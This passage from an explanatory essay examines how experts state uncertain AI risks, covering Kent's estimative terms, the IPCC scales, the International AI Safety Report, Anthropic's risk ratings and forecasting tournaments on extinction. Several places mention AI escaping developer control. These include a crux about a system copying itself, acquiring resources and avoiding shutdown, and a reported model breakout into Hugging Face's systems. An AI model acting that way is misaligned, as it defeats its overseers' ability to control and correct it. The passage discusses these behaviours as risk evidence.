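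A fault tree could still help people think about dangers with no failure record, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, by listing the ways such an escape might happen and showing which safeguards depend on one another. Lewis and colleagues recommended using the method this way when data were inadequate, stating the limits of what was known "without pressure to quantify". Asking language models for the missing probabilities would not solve the problem. They learn from much of the same text, so ten of them could agree on a number because they all make the same mistake.

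## The climate panel and the International AI Safety Report: uncertainty stated in words

When experts disagree about a risk and nobody can calculate it, an official report usually describes it in words such as "likely" or "low". People can sign the same sentence without agreeing on the odds, which makes the report easier to finish. But readers may not know what to do with such wording, and nobody can tell afterwards whether it was right.

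### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA official who helped produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

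Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what figure they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, even though they had worked on the text together and believed that they agreed. It was their office's 29th estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the other estimates contained the same confusion.

He and a colleague tried to fix the problem by attaching numbers to words. Their first scale had 11 levels, but they decided that intelligence was never good enough to justify such fine distinctions. The second had five:

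| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Writers were not to put "serious" or "distinct" in front of it, because those words hint at a probability without giving one.

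Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the scale gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meanings however carefully writers chose their words. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. His scale never became standard. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about other terms.

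Kent also noticed a problem with the scale that is worse for disasters. A writer who follows it has to call a 30% chance of something terrible "improbable", which sounds reassuring even though the risk is alarming.

### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, went further than Kent. Its 2010 guidance gave authors one scale for how likely something is and another for how good the grounds are for saying so. These are the main terms on the likelihood scale:

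| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Robust evidence and high agreement justify high confidence. The guidance warns readers not to treat confidence as a probability.

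The panel's 2013 report applied both scales to one finding. It called 1983–2012 "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, with medium confidence. "Likely" means the authors put the chance at 66% or more. The confidence rating describes the evidence, which for most of those centuries comes from tree rings, ice cores and other indirect records. Better records could raise the confidence to high without changing the likelihood.

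Stating confidence as well as probability tells readers how far the probability might move later. Moving the probability closer to 50% to reflect weak evidence would not tell them this. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another could have any bias, with every bias equally likely. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50% for both. After ten heads in a row, it is still 50% for the fair coin but about 92% for the other. Someone deciding whether to wait for more research would want to know how much the estimate could change.

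The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether ordinary readers understand the panel's likelihood terms. Their largest study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), covered 24 countries and 17 languages. Even when readers could look up the definitions, they consistently placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less likely than it was meant to be and "very unlikely" as more likely. Printing the range next to the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. It also helped readers tell the terms apart.

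Some of Kent's supporters wanted to print his chart inside the back cover of every estimate. Budescu's results suggest that this would have helped little, and that the numbers should appear in the sentence itself.

Another weakness of the panel's scale for describing catastrophic risks is that its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%. Forecasters who put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.005% and those who put it at 1% would all have to use that term.

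### The International AI Safety Report

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues wrote it to help governments with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may be stuck with rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people unprotected.

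For the years to 2030, they give no probabilities of their own. They write that progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically, and that experts have little consensus about which is most likely. Instead of odds, they offer four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
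| Progress slows | A useful assistant that struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Five decades of improving computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios help explain what might cause each outcome. Progress might stall because investment falls, for example, or accelerate because AI contributes more to its own development. The scenarios are much less useful for judging the experts afterwards, because they range from stagnation to superhuman ability and almost any outcome will resemble one of them. Two experts could endorse the same table even if one gave acceleration a 5% chance and the other gave it 60%. Members of Kent's board likewise agreed on the phrase "serious possibility"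 while having different probabilities in mind.

Bengio and colleagues are better at explaining why experts disagree. They list three main gaps in the evidence about future capabilities. Researchers can't reliably predict when a particular ability will appear, know little about how far shortages of data, energy, chips or money will slow progress, and have hardly any measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. On one test of research engineering, for instance, AI agents beat people at two-hour tasks but did worse at eight-hour ones. In the climate panel's terms, the claim that AI would soon greatly accelerate its own development had limited evidence and low agreement. The AI report conveys this in prose without grades, so readers cannot easily compare risks or see whether confidence has risen since the previous edition.

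Any numbers in the International AI Safety Report's discussion of 2030 come from other people's forecasts and trends. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The median rose to 18%, presumably for the superforecasters, when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These estimates are more informative than calling acceleration "plausible" because they show how much the groups disagree and which development would change their minds.

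Some of the forecasts the report borrowed soon looked too low. It quotes an expert panel's forecast that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but AI passed that score within seven months of the report's publication. The report also projects that, if task lengths keep doubling every seven months, AI will complete tasks of several hours with 80% success by 2027. METR already measured just over three hours at that success rate in May 2026. These misses are embarrassing, but readers could find them only because the report gave numbers and dates.

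The report could have printed its contributors' lowest, middle and highest estimates without asking them to agree on a single probability. More than 100 experts might never have agreed on one, and forcing it on them would have hidden their disagreement. In 1951, similarly, the State Department would have learned far more from "our estimates range from 20% to 80%" than from "serious possibility".

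### Plans for several futures

In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues accept that the disagreement may last until events settle it. They advise governments to spend less effort on predicting when human-level AI will arrive and more on preparing for a range of possibilities. They point out that military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

The review also grades evidence in a way that resembles the climate panel's confidence scale. It rates trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of a specific year as weak ones. Language models wrote most of the draft, and RAND staff directed and checked the work. The review's value lies in summarizing published arguments.

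Planning under deep uncertainty means choosing a policy when people cannot agree on the odds, or even on how the world works. One common method is to look for the plan that never turns out much worse than the best alternative. Suppose a government is choosing between three plans and estimates the total cost of each, including any harm from AI, in billions of dollars. The figures are invented:

| Plan | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates | Largest regret |
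|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 80 |
| Build testing capacity and review the rules yearly | 5 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| License all advanced AI now | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |

A plan's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that future. If progress accelerates, waiting costs 100 and licensing, the best plan, costs 20, so the regret from waiting is 80. Testing capacity has the smallest maximum regret, although it is the best plan in only one of the three futures.

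Probabilities still matter, but rough ones may be enough. With these costs, testing capacity has the lowest average cost as long as the chance that progress slows is below 80% and the chance that it accelerates is below about 43%. Two ministers who put the chance of acceleration at 10% and 40% could therefore still choose the same plan.

The costs are as hard to estimate as the odds, and this is the method's weak point. If testing capacity left a cost of 110 in the accelerated future instead of 40, its largest regret would be 90 and licensing would be the better choice. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that adding a sufficiently terrible future to the table can justify almost any precaution. They also note that excessive rules can do unseen damage, such as research that never takes place.

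Their own list of measures that make sense in most futures includes technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on timing. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if dangerous AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense if it is not. Even a government that plans to respond only once unemployment appears has to prepare early, because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

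A flexible plan also needs a reason to change course. The review's summary recommends concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. A later chapter casts more doubt on automatic "trip wires", because AI has already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. The two passages are compatible if a trigger obliges officials to reconsider but does not dictate what they do. Officials could still reconsider and do nothing, though a deadline for a public explanation would make this harder.

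The approach may also be too slow. Some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their preparations might not be ready by then.

### How Anthropic rates its own risks

Anthropic's risk ratings have the same difficulties as those of official panels. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic was also less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Like the climate panel, Anthropic treated the size of a risk and the quality of the evidence separately.

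Readers can draw very different estimates of risk from the same words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment that is widespread and undetected is "very unlikely" in its models, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it. A reader who takes these to mean 10% and 60% would put the chance of misalignment that safeguards fail to contain at 10% × 40%, or 4%. A reader who takes them to mean 1% and 75% would put it at 1% × 25%, or 0.25%, one-sixteenth as much.

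Anthropic rates the risk from automated research separately. In February it called the risk of catastrophe "very low", and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that rating. By August Anthropic had raised the rating to "low". METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

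METR and Anthropic could both say "low" while one meant 0.01% and the other 2%, so their agreement is less informative than their disagreement. A threshold can be more specific. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra describes it, requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, whereas Cotra thought it already had. Outsiders with access to the data could settle much of that dispute by measuring the rate, although they could still argue about whether the speed-up was "plausibly" due to AI.

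### What a reader can act on and check

A hospital network that could spend $1 million on backups to avoid a $20 million loss from a cyberattack should buy them if the chance of the attack is above 5%. The word "unlikely" doesn't help it decide, and neither does the climate panel's 0–10% range for "very unlikely", because both include figures on either side of 5%. A range of 2–4% would be enough to decide, because all of it is below 5%. But the network also has to know which systems to back up and for how long, and a scenario of a week without computers is more useful for that than any probability.

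The width and position of a range also determine what we can learn from the results. Suppose a panel calls 50 independent findings "likely" and all 50 prove correct. That record fits the climate panel's definition, because "likely" extends to 100%, even if the authors were far too timid. Kent's "probable" stops at 87%. If each finding had an 87% chance of being correct, all 50 would prove correct only about once in 1,000 tries, so a perfect record would show that authors using his term had been too timid.

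A panel that rates a single catastrophe will never have 50 results to check. But it can forecast the steps that would come first, such as a test score or a measured speed-up in research, and give each a probability and a date. In 2030, readers of the *International AI Safety Report* will be able to tell which of its four scenarios came closest, but not whether its experts had expected that one.

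## Probabilities of human extinction from AI

The *International AI Safety Report* gave no odds of its own for the future of AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked participants for exact probabilities of disaster. One question was about human extinction, which meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left alive. Another was about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimates for AI were:

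| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts also disagreed with one another. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Months of paid debate changed few participants' minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some participants later blamed the format, which relied mostly on written comments. One recalled waiting over a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about extinction.

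Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it did not show whose estimates to believe. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Part of the disagreement is therefore probably about how fragile the world is, and learning more about AI would not resolve that part.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

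A forecast about 2100 will take most of a lifetime to resolve, and nobody would be left to reward a correct prediction of extinction. The tournament therefore used the method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully has a reason to do the same.

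The paper gives an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie predict how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each could guess zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could win by all guessing zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, they have to do it too to win.

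Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 by asking 1,284 people ten questions about topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases at the end of that month. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group's prizes did not depend on their forecasts. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. When the researchers scored the whole range of each forecast, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid for matching.

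That is good evidence that the method works on questions where research leads people to similar answers, but people can study extinction from AI for months and still disagree. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% but expects the other group's median to be 0.4% would earn more by answering 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, but experts and superforecasters in the tournament held different views. The published medians also give future participants an easy number to copy, so estimates could become more similar without anyone having learned anything about AI.

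Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Their skill at predicting forecasts is only weak evidence that they understood the risk itself.

### Looking for events that would change minds

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller and more intensive debate that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

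In one project, a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said they had changed their estimates for reasons other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

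The two groups also looked for cruxes, events that would change people's minds about the larger question, and mostly chose ones whose outcomes would be known by 2030. An example with partly invented numbers shows how a crux can narrow a disagreement. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and gives a warning sign a 40% chance of appearing. She would move to 26% if it appeared and 16% if it did not. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and gives the sign a 1% chance. He would move to 1% if it appeared and 0.11% if it did not.

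Neither forecaster expects their own estimate to change on average. But the sceptic doubts that the sign will appear, so he expects the worried forecaster's estimate to fall to about 16%, while she expects his to rise to about 0.5%. A crux can therefore reduce the gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is to occur. If the sign did appear, the gap would widen from 20 percentage points to 25, although the worried forecaster's estimate would be 26 times the sceptic's, down from 167 times.

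One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance but would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The worried group would also change its estimate substantially if major powers fought a long war, perhaps because the war would drive a race to build more powerful AI.

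Even so, resolving one of the top cruxes would narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points, or 5%. The economic effects of AI and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes. This suggests that AI's results in mathematics, which forecasters badly underestimated, would not have settled the argument.

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450.

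The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group pointed out that humans had driven many less intelligent species to extinction. One reader commented on the study that the worried group also thought survival would require many things to go right. On that view, the sceptics were relying on a long chain of assumptions too.

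### Have the cruxes happened?

As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have announced a finding that meets the crux about copying and shutdown. In the nearest event, in July, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). This is evidence that a model can escape, but the crux also requires an independent group to conclude that a system can acquire resources and keep itself running.

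People may also disagree about whether this crux has occurred. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued that one criterion was much harder than the others, because large models need specialised hardware and meeting the criterion would take a team of human engineers. A system could therefore be alarming in most of the ways the sceptics had in mind and still not count as meeting the crux.

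One strong crux was whether two major powers would declare war on each other and fight for a year, and none have. Another was whether other participants would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's later expert panel provides some indirect evidence on this, though it asked different people a different question. On that panel, 264 experts and superforecasters predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-level scale. The second time, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. This suggests that a few months of rapid progress does not change most people's minds much.

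### What faster progress would do to the risk

The same panel, LEAP, estimated the risk of catastrophe between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median experts' chances that more than 10% of people would die within five years in an AI-related catastrophe:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
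|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts thought smaller disasters were far more likely. They gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some panellists thought such events would lead governments to act before anything worse happened.

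A simplified calculation shows how news about AI progress should change the estimate for 2100. Suppose slow and rapid progress are the only possibilities, and a forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance. The total risk is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If new results raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, the total becomes

0.60 × 10% + 0.40 × 2% = 6.8%

The chance of rapid progress has more than doubled, but the risk has risen by only 2.8 percentage points. On these figures, the total risk would stay between 2% and 10% however fast AI progressed. Someone who puts the risk at 50% must therefore disagree with the median expert about how dangerous powerful AI would be, not only about when it will arrive.

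Forecasters also have to allow for moderate progress, and the probability they give each scenario may depend on what they are asked. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert in 2025 gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress. A reader objected that the survey had asked which scenario panellists would later choose as the closest match to events, so the figures were not the probabilities of the scenarios happening.

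A later survey supports the objection. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance of agreement by 2039. The rapid scenario looks at least as demanding, so a 23% chance of reaching it by 2030 seems too high. Averages and medians can differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

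The table also doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. Karger and colleagues explain a similar problem with forecasts about face masks. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster might expect more deaths under a mask mandate while still believing that masks save lives. Similarly, rapid AI progress might be more likely in a world where governments regulate badly, and the bad regulation would itself add to the danger.

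### The argument against using these numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a forecaster's guess is not good enough. They consider three ways to justify a probability and reject all three for this risk.

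Forecasters have no records of similar cases from which to estimate the chance of human extinction from AI, as an insurer has for car crashes. They have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid devastate human civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often larger ones should happen. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

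The last option is to trust people with good forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that ordinary scores hardly penalise forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million, and it doesn't happen, the penalty added to their total Brier score is only 0.0001. It would take 2,500 such forecasts to add as much as one forecast of 50%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if two forecasters both knew the true probabilities, but one never gave an answer below 1%, it could take about a trillion forecasts to tell from Brier scores which was better.

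That number overstates the problem, because the two forecasters would give different answers for only about one in 100 of the imagined events. A test using only rare events would be much quicker. If 1,000 independent events each had a 1% chance, the chance that none would happen is about one in 23,000, so if none happened, a forecaster who had given 1% to each would look wrong. But someone who is good at predicting rare floods may still be bad at predicting extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a forecasting record cannot settle the question, even if skill with small probabilities is easier to test than they suggest.

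They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting. This is plausible, but they leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They argue that people who want to restrict AI have to justify their numbers, while those who oppose restrictions do not. That is a reasonable view about the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

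Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of nearer, more clearly defined events, such as AI's effects on employment. Narayanan also co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on the LEAP panel.

### Why people use them anyway

One reply is that governments can't avoid the question by refusing to give a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that doing nothing is also a choice, so officials have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. Karger likewise argues that people in policy debates already rely on forecasts but rarely state them.

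Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety programme costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of harm. The programme is worth the money if the risk is above 0.01%. Unless it has some other objection, a government that understands these figures and still rejects the programme is acting as though the risk is lower than that. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts both put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 far above 0.01%, so they could agree on the programme without settling their dispute. If the programme cost $1 trillion, the median expert would support it but the median superforecaster would not, because the risk would have to be above 10% to justify the cost.

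This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But they also think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if the evidence is too weak to estimate the risk. Their planned explanation would have to address this question, because unreliable estimates weaken confident claims on both sides.

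The other main reply is that giving numbers exposes disagreements that are hidden when people use only words. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, imagines two people who both say they would worry more about extinction if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. One would raise their probability of extinction from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the other from 10% to 10.2%. The first person had given the attack a 1% chance and the second had given it 80%, so the attack would surprise the first far more.

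Hickman's example contains a mistake. If the attack has a 1% chance and would raise the risk to one in a thousand, that possibility alone contributes one in 100,000 to the total. The first person's starting estimate of one in a million is therefore ten times too low to be consistent with their other answers. The mistake helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if both people had only called extinction "very unlikely".

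### Wording and ranges

Some estimates may depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who gave their answers as odds, such as one in a million, put extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. The odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, so the format may not explain the whole difference. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were probably less sensitive to wording, because many experts already had firm views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a tenfold effect could have lowered the experts' estimate from 3% to 0.3%, close to the superforecasters' estimate.

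Estimates also depend on how a catastrophe is defined. Axios reports that experts surveyed by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland gave a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause harm that could kill millions. But the study's definition of a catastrophic outcome also included financial losses above $100 billion. The result therefore doesn't contradict the LEAP experts, who estimated the chance that a tenth of humanity would die.

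A range would at least show how unsure people are. *Extinction of the human species* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century at about one in six, but meant such estimates only to give the right order of magnitude. If that means his figure could be off by a factor of three either way, the range runs from about 6% to 50%.

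Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting two numbers, belief and plausibility. Imagine you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. Its plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden sides could also have stars. If you assumed that the hidden sides resembled the visible ones, you would give a probability of 1/3.

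For AI, belief measures the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and plausibility is 100% minus the evidence that it won't. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by all the evidence for and against it, ignoring what is unknown. Suppose a sceptic and a worried expert both assign 0.05% to evidence for a catastrophe. The sceptic assigns 49.95% to evidence against it, the worried expert assigns only 0.15%, and both treat the rest as unknown. The sceptic's probability is then 0.1% and the worried expert's is 25%, even though they agree on the evidence for a catastrophe.

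This shows where two people disagree more clearly than a single probability does, but it also shows how weak the basis for a 25% estimate could be. The worried expert in the example considers 99.8% of the question unknown, so the range runs from 0.05% (belief) to 99.85% (plausibility), and almost any policy could be right for some number in that range.

Combining several experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If they regard everything else as unknown, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%, because each expert's evidence adds to the other's. If they are instead 85% and 80% confident that it won't happen, their combined belief in a catastrophe is about 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn therefore suggests that officials who ask experts for a probability should also ask how strong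 the evidence is on each side.
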